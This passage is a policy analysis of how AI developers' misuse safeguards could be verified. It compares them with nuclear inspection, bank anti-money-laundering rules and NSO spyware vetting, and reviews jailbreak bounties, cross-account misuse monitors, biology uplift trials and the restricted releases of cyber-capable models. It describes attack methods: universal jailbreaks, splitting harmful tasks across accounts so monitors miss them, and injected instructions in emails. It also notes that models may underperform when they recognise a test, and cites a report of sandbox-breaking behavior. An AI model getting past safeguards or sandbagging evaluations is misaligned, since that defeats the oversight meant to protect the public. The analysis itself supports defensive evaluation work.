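Logs are more promising. Every request to a developer's model runs on machines that the developer or a cloud platform controls, and someone usually pays for it. An auditor could compare how much text customers paid for with how much the monitoring system examined. If customers paid for ten billion words and the system examined nine billion, the developer would have to explain the difference. This is quite close to material accounting, and it would catch a developer that secretly exempts a large customer from monitoring.

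But balanced books would show only that the monitoring was complete, not that it detected harmful requests. They would still balance after a customer copied an exploit and gave it to a friend. They also wouldn't cover stolen weights running on somebody else's machines, the equivalent of Iraq's undeclared buildings. Because the developer writes most of the records, the auditor would also need something like the inspectors' seals. For models that run on a cloud platform, the platform's separate usage figures could serve this purpose.

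### Why banks report too much and catch little

Banks also have no physical material to count, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium, and nearly all their customers are honest. A bank must identify each new customer and, if the customer is a company, its owners. Software then flags transactions that don't fit the customer, and staff review them. If staff still suspect a crime, they send a suspicious-activity report to a government office without telling the customer. American banks generally have 30 days to file the report after detecting grounds for it, and by then the money may have passed through several countries.

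Anti-money-laundering checks have very poor results by the usual measure, the share of criminal money that authorities seize or freeze. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (2011), in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows*, estimated that share at less than 1% worldwide, and probably about 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) that EU authorities froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds from 2010 to 2014 and eventually confiscated 1.1%. Pol (2020), in *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?*, estimated that anti-money-laundering policy has an effect of less than 0.1% on criminal finances, and calculated that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, estimated the worldwide cost of compliance at $206 billion in 2023.

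These percentages are rough, because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. They also leave out some benefits. Police use the reports in investigations that don't end in a seizure, and criminals have to pay launderers, which makes crime less profitable. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that customer vetting and reporting will catch most misusers.

The fines fall mainly on banks and can be large. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years, while three laundering networks moved over $670 million through its accounts.

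Takáts (2011) explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* how heavy fines can also make the reports less useful. A bank may be fined for failing to report a launderer but pays almost nothing for reporting an honest customer. If the fine is high enough, the bank's safest policy is to report everything slightly unusual, and the government then learns little from any one report. In the extreme case, a bank that reports every transaction tells the authorities no more than one that reports none. Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

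*Getting to Effectiveness* (Bank Policy Institute, 2018), a report by a lobby group for American banks, surveyed 19 institutions. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median institution that kept track, about 4% of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. If that share held across all the reports, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry. The banks have an interest in making the system look wasteful, and police can use a report without contacting the bank, so the true share of useful reports is probably higher than 4%.

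Banks close some honest customers' accounts, which bankers call de-risking. Suppose a small money-transfer firm earns a bank $500 a year and costs $2,000 a year to check. The bank loses money on the firm even if it is honest, and the risk of a fine gives the bank another reason to drop it. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) found that profitability was the main reason banks dropped such customers. The most affected included small money-transfer firms and charities working in dangerous countries, so those who lose out are often poor families waiting for money from abroad.

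A developer could easily do the same to a two-person security firm that needs a lot of vetting and buys little. But the developer has one advantage over a bank, because it can often read what a customer asked for, while a bank sees only the payment, such as $9,000 to a company in Cyprus.

### NSO Group's vetted customers

Commercial spyware is the closest of these comparisons. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, a program that breaks into a phone and reads what is on it. NSO sells to government agencies and decides which ones to serve. It reported 56 customers in 31 countries in its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023).

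On paper, NSO's vetting is more demanding than much of what AI developers do. The company scores each country from 1 to 100 using outside measures of press freedom, corruption and the rule of law, and refuses to sell to countries that score below 25. It also has a list of 58 countries it won't deal with. For riskier sales, it orders reports from outside investigators and may limit the number of phones a customer can infect. The Israeli defence ministry must also approve each sale of Pegasus. NSO says it rejected about 10% of new opportunities from 2021 to 2023 because of human rights concerns.

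After a sale, NSO relies heavily on the customer to police itself. The contract requires the customer to use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime, to investigate allegations of abuse and to tell NSO the result. NSO can't see in real time whom its customers target, and it designed the system so that unauthorised people, apparently including its own staff, can't read the logs. It says governments should not share such information with a private company.

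Between January 2021 and the end of 2023, the spyware maker NSO received 39 reports of possible misuse, opened 19 investigations and stopped dealing with six customers. The vast majority of the recent allegations came from outside the company, mostly from journalists and human rights groups. NSO credits its compliance work for a fall in reports, but outsiders may have found less of the misuse. TechCrunch's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* (2026) reports that NSO lost $57 million in revenue by suspending or terminating six customers. For 2024, NSO reported three investigations and one terminated customer, but its report for 2025 gave no such figures.

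In 2021 a group of news organisations revealed that customers had used Pegasus to spy on hundreds of journalists, politicians and activists, and the US government blacklisted NSO the same year. The abuse has continued. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* (2026) describes a member of Serbia's student protest movement whose phone was infected in December 2025 and January 2026. The activist learned of the infection from an Apple warning, and Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, then confirmed it. In October 2026, Citizen Lab reported that someone had also used Pegasus on the rector of the University of Belgrade, according to The Times of Israel's *Serbian opposition figure targeted with Israeli-made spyware, research group says*. NSO didn't respond to requests for comment on the rector's case.

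### What WhatsApp won and couldn't enforce

In May 2019, NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to put Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp sued that October. NSO argued that much of the evidence, including its code, was a state secret that it couldn't legally produce in the United States. Davis Polk, WhatsApp's law firm, says it won that dispute and obtained the evidence. Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable in December 2024.

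A jury then awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*). NSO therefore owed roughly $3,200 per device. The total was less than half the $9.5 million in revenue that NSO said it lost on average for each customer it cut off.

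Hamilton also permanently banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp, which may cost the company far more. NSO had told her such a ban could put it out of business, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp* reports. But the ban doesn't cover NSO's customers. Hamilton refused to extend it to foreign governments because they weren't parties to the case, according to Ars Technica's *NSO permanently barred from targeting WhatsApp users with Pegasus spyware* (2025).

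In June 2026 WhatsApp went back to court, claiming that NSO had broken the ban by setting up 23 new accounts and sending malicious links. Its evidence was a statement from one investigator at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, who said the accounts matched technical patterns that Meta had previously linked to NSO. WhatsApp wouldn't reveal the patterns, because NSO could then avoid them. On October 16, 2026, Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. She ruled that WhatsApp hadn't proved a violation by clear and convincing evidence, but she didn't find that NSO had obeyed the ban. She wrote that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk in choosing to limit the level of detail" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). The wording of the ban also hurt WhatsApp. *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking* (Dreid, 2026) reports that the ban stopped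 NSO from creating accounts but not from using accounts it already had.

NSO's appeal against the original judgment was still undecided in August 2026. Victims have had less success than WhatsApp. On September 30, 2026, a federal court in California dismissed a case against NSO by journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation. The journalists plan to appeal.

### Why did NSO's vetting fail?

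NSO vetted the agencies that bought Pegasus but couldn't watch how they used it. A police force may use Pegasus against drug traffickers one week and against a journalist the next. The seller can't predict from a country's score which officer will do this, and can't use a contract to detect it afterwards if only the customer's employees can see the targets.

The people who decided on NSO's sales also depended on them. The chief executive, head of business and general counsel reviewed every proposed sale, with support from a compliance team of three lawyers. A board committee could veto risky sales, but its five members included the chief executive and general counsel, and only one independent director. NSO did give up revenue when it terminated customers, so its rules had some effect. The vetting may also have kept Pegasus from even worse governments, but nobody outside NSO can measure this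 because the company doesn't name the customers it rejects.

Deterrence had little chance of working, because a government that spies on its opponents is unlikely to prosecute itself. The worst it could usually expect was to lose the product, and only if outsiders found an infected phone and convinced NSO that its spyware had been misused.

Most AI customers are companies, which courts can reach, and a developer can usually see far more of what its customers do than NSO could. The developer loses that visibility under zero data retention, or on a cloud platform that keeps prompts from it, where it knows who the customer is but little about what the customer does. Sending alerts only to the customer also resembles NSO's clause that left agencies to investigate themselves.

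### Independence, evidence and penalties

In all of these cases, those best placed to see the misuse had the least reason to look for it. TD Bank had records of every transaction and saved money by not checking them. NSO could have designed Pegasus to let the company see more of how it was used, but its customers wanted secrecy. Citizen Lab had a strong reason to look, but no right to examine anything except phones that victims handed over. IAEA inspectors come closest to having both independence and access, though a state has a say in which inspectors the agency sends. Cochran also notes that tight budgets and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the agency's own goals require.

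Evidence of misuse is often too sensitive to publish, and WhatsApp lost its contempt motion partly for that reason. Confidential reporting partly solves this problem in nuclear inspection and banking. States make their declarations to the IAEA, banks send their reports to a government office, and both recipients keep the information secret. A developer could similarly show its detection methods to an independent auditor or regulator bound to secrecy, who could test its claims without teaching attackers how to avoid detection.

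None of the organisations doing the checking can seriously punish whoever misuses the product. The IAEA has to go to the Security Council, and a bank or NSO can do little more than drop the customer. Governments can fine the seller instead, but fining it for each criminal it misses encourages the flood of reports that Takáts described. A fine for leaving 92% of transactions unmonitored is much less likely to do that, because the seller can avoid it by monitoring properly, without reporting every customer who looks slightly odd.

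## Controlled tests of blocking, detection and the help models give

Unlike NSO, an AI developer can usually see its customers' requests, so its safeguards depend more on whether software can recognise the few harmful ones. Researchers have tested this by paying people to attack the safeguards and by hiding simulated attacks among harmless conversations. They have also measured how much the models help beginners in a biology laboratory, which affects how much harm the safeguards need to prevent.

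### Training a classifier to block

Anthropic's researchers have published detailed tests of their own blocking system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had two classifiers. The input classifier reads each request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers, but also more harmless ones.

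The training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual training to refuse then writes example requests and answers for each permitted and forbidden category. The researchers translate and reword these examples, add known jailbreak styles, and train the classifiers to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. If they learn of a new danger, they can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

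To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. It had to work on ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a mistake in the set-up let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that tests of a whole system can reveal weaknesses in parts that work properly on their own.

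The prototype used in the long human test refused far more requests than later versions. An improved system for blocking help with chemical weapons stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a blocking system that adds 3.5% as much computation as the older design did. Its classifier reads an answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. A probe, which is a simple formula that uses numbers the model already computes while writing, first screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the full classifier.

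In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of them. Some of these were presumably harmful, so the share of traffic wrongly flagged was probably a little lower. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so biologists will probably be wrongly flagged more often than customers asking about everyday topics. An updated version of the older design had already reduced refusals to 0.073%, so the new design's main advantage is its lower cost.

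Paid testers then made about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but the numbers are too small to show that the new system is stronger. Testers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older design in 695,000 attempts, and at that rate 198,000 attempts would find one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also report that testers found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but that experts outside the bounty programme found one using substantial effort and automated tools.

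Bypassing a classifier can also make the model less useful. Two methods of bypassing the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% with one method and 32% with the other. Cunningham and colleagues still expect attackers to find methods that degrade the answers less.

### How long do safeguards hold against experts?

The British AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to break a developer's safeguards. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that they had broken the safeguards of every frontier system they tested. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. Davies attributed such increases to engineering effort and reported that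 more capable models were barely harder to break.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that safeguards were improving but remained vulnerable. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, but protection varied between companies. The institute says its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

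Six hours of work will stop a casual user but not a determined group. It also matters whether an attacker has to repeat the work. The earlier calculation of how delay discourages novices assumed that evading safeguards took a day for each of 60 answers. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker spends a few hours once and then gets every answer at normal speed until the developer notices. A novice would need longer than an expert to find one, but almost no time if someone gives it to him.

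However, the search for a jailbreak can be easy to notice if the developer looks at multiple requests together. On one system, the British team sent thousands of automated prompts before finding a jailbreak that worked.

### Catching misuse that no single request reveals

Suppose one account asks a model to map a company's network, another asks it to check whether some passwords work, and a third asks for a program to copy files. IT staff make requests like these every day. The requests look like a break-in only to someone who sees all three and notices that they concern the same company.

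*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that detection improved when a monitor kept a list of each user's most suspicious requests, even if the user also sent many harmless ones. But this doesn't help if the attacker uses several accounts.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that works across accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into numbers that represent its meaning and groups it with similar requests from other users. If a single request's score or a group's total score is high enough, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The system adds negligible delay for about 99% of traffic.

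To test it, the researchers had AI agents attempt 50 hacking exercises in pieces, so that each conversation looked like ordinary engineering. They hid these conversations among 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | What the monitor reads | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
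|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Several accounts | 81–87% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Several accounts | 66% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Several accounts | 85% | 4.30% |

Reading across accounts caught about 11 percentage points more attacks at the same false-positive rate, or the same number of attacks with half as many false positives. It also caught them about 30% earlier. The attackers were hiding substantial help. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard exercises alone, but solved 37–40% when it could delegate pieces to the stronger GPT‑5.2.

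These false-positive rates are far too high for automatic blocking on a mass-market service. At a rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly refuse 14,700 conversations in every million, compared with the 1,000 wrongly flagged accounts that overwhelmed reviewers in the earlier base-rate example. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew. The harmless conversations came from coding and web-browsing tasks, so the test doesn't show how often the monitor would refuse a penetration tester.

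Six people with full access to the monitor's scores also attacked successive versions of it for two months, and the researchers tried to fix the weaknesses this exposed. The monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because attackers reused variations of the same attempt under new accounts. Brown and colleagues conclude that their method helps but doesn't solve the problem, since an attacker who works hard enough can still hide.

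Even a monitor that recognises an attack may flag it at the wrong time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated conversations. With each monitor allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, most caught 78–96% of the harmful tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking steps. But the best monitor first flagged the conversation between the agent's first harmful act and the completion of the attack only about half the time. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag can prevent harm, but it may give a reviewer little to act on, and automatic blocking at that stage would interrupt honest work that begins the same way.

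Most monitors also flagged 28–48% of the conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful, but the request is still useful evidence for a developer looking for misusers.

They also simulated attacks in which the user is honest but the agent reads an email or other document containing a malicious instruction. A monitor that judged whether the tasks in a conversation looked harmful did no better than chance at telling these conversations from harmless ones. A monitor that judged the agent's actions scored a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one 98.5% of the time. So a developer that watches only for malicious customers may miss these attacks.

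According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), monitoring can't both spare honest users and withstand persistent attackers unless the developer can link accounts to people or has some other independent check. Developers therefore have a reason to vet customers even when selling widely, since vetting makes it harder to open dozens of unconnected accounts. Zero data retention may rule out monitoring across requests.

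### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of how much AI models help novices. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and used a virus common in gene therapy instead of a dangerous one.

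The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much help they could give, not how much an ordinary customer would get. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the effect of AI is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a cut of about three-quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without it, and the forecasters they surveyed had expected 27% and 12%. At the low rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling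 of the odds of success.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest hindrance and substantial help. The AI group got further on average, leading at 21 of 22 steps. In growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The trial is therefore evidence against very large benefits from mid-2025 models, but it doesn't show that they gave no help.

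The participants didn't always use the models well, and the models were often wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

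### Would late-2026 models help more?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and found that bad advice, as well as any lack of manual skill, held the novices back. The mid-2025 models often gave incorrect instructions, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, while 2026 models gave more accurate ones. Better advice might therefore have helped more participants succeed, but how many is unknown, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

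Computer-based tests show much larger benefits than the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices attempted written, multiple-choice and programming tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions about laboratory problems, experts scored 22% and novices with AI scored 28%, but the latest models scored 55–61% by themselves. The novices used earlier models, which may explain part of the gap. They may also have failed to get the models' best answers or to recognise them.

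Results from the developers are harder to check. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial that found no significant benefit from Claude 3, and a later one that reported a 2.53-fold benefit from Claude Opus 4. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) states that only Anthropic runs such trials with experts, and that outsiders can't replicate them. It also warns that a model that recognises a test may perform below its real ability and so look safer than it is.

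A newer trial, described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), had only 20 participants and no laboratory work. The participants, all novices, had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used a model called Beam, before its launch, and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial is weak evidence for this because it had no group without an AI model. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 is a better test of whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger, though 20 people are too few for a reliable answer.

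### What paid testers and volunteers can't show

Testers looking for a bounty can stop when the prize no longer seems worth the time, whereas a state's hackers may have months, colleagues and several models to work with. The novices in the laboratory trial couldn't study outside their sessions or ask anyone for help, as a real attacker could. But the novices had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials themselves, so the trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt.

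Trials of this size also can't detect the small changes that matter most for biological weapons. In the earlier calculation, raising one attacker's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points added $1 billion a year in expected harm. A trial would need nearly a million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 6.7%. Detecting a rise of one percentage point would still take about 10,000 people in each group.

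These experiments help estimate the probability of detection in Becker's condition, but none of them measures how much that probability deters people. Testers invited by the developer to attack its model have no reason to fear the police, and Brown and colleagues used simulated attackers, which can't be deterred.

A developer could test this by telling a random half of its new customers that staff review suspicious use and report crimes, then comparing how many accounts its monitors flag in each half. But if 20 in a million accounts are malicious and the warning halves that, a test with a million accounts in each group would compare about 20 misusers with 10, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a clear fall in flags would be hard to interpret, because the warning might have persuaded some misusers to hide better instead of giving up.

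## What limiting the customers achieved in 2026

Tests with volunteers cannot show what happens when a developer refuses to sell a working model to almost everyone. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. In February, OpenAI had begun a different kind of restricted release called Trusted Access for Cyber, later renamed Daybreak. The programme takes applications from organisations and individuals and relies heavily on identity checks.

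### Anthropic picks its partners

Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could search their own code and open-source code for vulnerabilities, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and carry out penetration tests. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

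Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to gain time. It expected other developers to match the model before long, and wanted the owners of the most widely used software to fix its flaws first. The software developer Simon Willison found this argument convincing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Many were suppliers whose code other organisations depend on, and the group included power, water and healthcare companies.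 Anthropic didn't publish the names, but Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos* cites a Financial Times report that listed Samsung, the payments network Swift, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

### OpenAI asks for a passport and a security key

OpenAI's programme was meant for many more people, and in April 2026 the company said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals need a paid plan and have to pass a government ID check run by a company called Persona. OpenAI also considers other signs of trustworthiness, such as the security of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations describe their security work and the workspace they plan to use. Passing the identity check doesn't guarantee approval, and OpenAI warns that a commercial contract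 doesn't either.

Individuals must also log in with a physical security key. Sources date this rule differently because OpenAI tightened it in stages. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) required individuals with access to the most permissive models to use a stricter login from June 1, but a passkey stored in software was enough. Biometric Update and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, give September 1 as the date from which members needed a hardware key. The November version of OpenAI's instructions gives existing individual members until October 1 and rules out software passkeys. October 1 is therefore the best date for the final deadline, and OpenAI may have allowed existing members an extra month.

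Members without a key can still use ChatGPT, but with the ordinary safeguards. The rule doesn't cover organisations, which have their own onboarding requirements. In April OpenAI let them attest instead that their staff used a phishing-resistant login.

A hardware key stops a thief who has tricked a member into revealing a password, while an ID check should deter the member himself from misuse, because the police can find him if OpenAI reports him. A state that can supply a real employee with a real passport would pass both checks.

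### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, about six weeks after the launch, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their software. Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

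Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and for these it published what happened after the model reported a flaw.

| Open-source vulnerabilities rated high or critical, by May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported by Mythos Preview, using its own severity ratings | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and high or critical | 1,094 |
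| Disclosed to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws the model reported were real, but it often overstated their severity. Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws they knew about, which is the larger problem. The share was low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced patches. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

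Companies can fix their own code much faster than open-source projects can. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests patches, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The tool ran on Opus 4.7, a generally available model. The comparison with open source is unfair in some ways, because the severities may differ and a company doesn't need to persuade a volunteer to accept its patch. It still suggests that for much defensive work, having enough people to fix flaws matters more than having the strongest model to find them.

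None of these figures measures how many attacks Glasswing prevented. Attackers might not have found some of the flaws for years, and a patch protects only those who install it. When Anthropic (2026) announced a broader programme for infrastructure and open-source software on October 8, it conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The admission is significant because Anthropic had an incentive to present Glasswing as a success.

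### Defenders who had to wait

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By then it had given about 200 organisations access, at most 0.2% of that number. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

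The order in which Anthropic admitted customers reflected whom it knew and trusted as well as who was at risk. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, while British banks were still waiting later in April, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks*. By then the governor of the Bank of England was urging regulators to assess the threat quickly. India's national cyber agency, CERT-In, was a candidate for access in June but had only recently received it by November, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. Even then it ran only small experiments, because it didn't want to send sensitive government data to a model on someone else's servers.

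Being left out harmed defenders less than one might conclude from these numbers. If Mozilla fixes Firefox, every Firefox user benefits, so giving access to suppliers of widely used software was a sensible way to protect people who never used Mythos. Anthropic also dropped its initial confidentiality terms and let partners publish what they found, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. But suppliers' patches don't fix software that a hospital wrote for itself or a server that its staff misconfigured.

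In August Anthropic found a way to help some of these defenders without giving them the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Claude Security would use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to scan code for any customer on an enterprise plan. The customer submits code and receives a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but can't ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos into their products on the same principle.

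This removes the most dangerous output, but an attacker could submit a copy of an open-source program instead of his own code and use the list of flaws to find where to attack. He would still need to write the exploit himself or get another model to do it.

### Unapproved users of Mythos

The short customer list didn't keep everyone else out. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of people from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the intrusion had reached its own systems.

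The public learned of the access from journalists, so the episode is no evidence that having few customers to watch ensures a developer will notice intruders. It is only weak evidence that monitoring failed, though, since a company can detect an intrusion without announcing it. The episode also exposes a gap in the earlier leak calculation, which counted only customers. A developer's contractors can leak access too, and that risk would remain even if the developer had no customers.

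### One model under two names

On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos generally, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5, the widely sold version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and it largely gave up on precision by giving Fable a wide safety margin.

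Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are also the same model and cost the same, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a Fable customer asks for help with a penetration test, a classifier blocks the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. A customer who needs help that Fable blocks can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

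Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the widely sold model, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocks doesn't confirm this, because blocks would fall whether the classifiers had become more accurate or had started letting more harmful requests through.

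The split lets Anthropic sell nearly all of a model's abilities to everyone and restrict only the few that help attackers most. But the restriction depends on the classifiers, and if someone finds a reliable way past them, anyone with a Fable account could use the abilities reserved for Mythos accounts.

### Eighteen days in June

The US government seems to have worried about this. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic received an export-control directive ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut down both models for every customer.

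The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials apparently knew of a jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, this revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic claimed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT‑5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. It also argued that recalling models over such narrow findings would stop all developers from releasing anything new.

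This is Anthropic's account, and the government might have had evidence that it didn't share. But if Anthropic is right, the order prevented almost no harm, because an attacker could have switched to GPT‑5.5. The order was certainly very disruptive, since every paying customer lost a product overnight.

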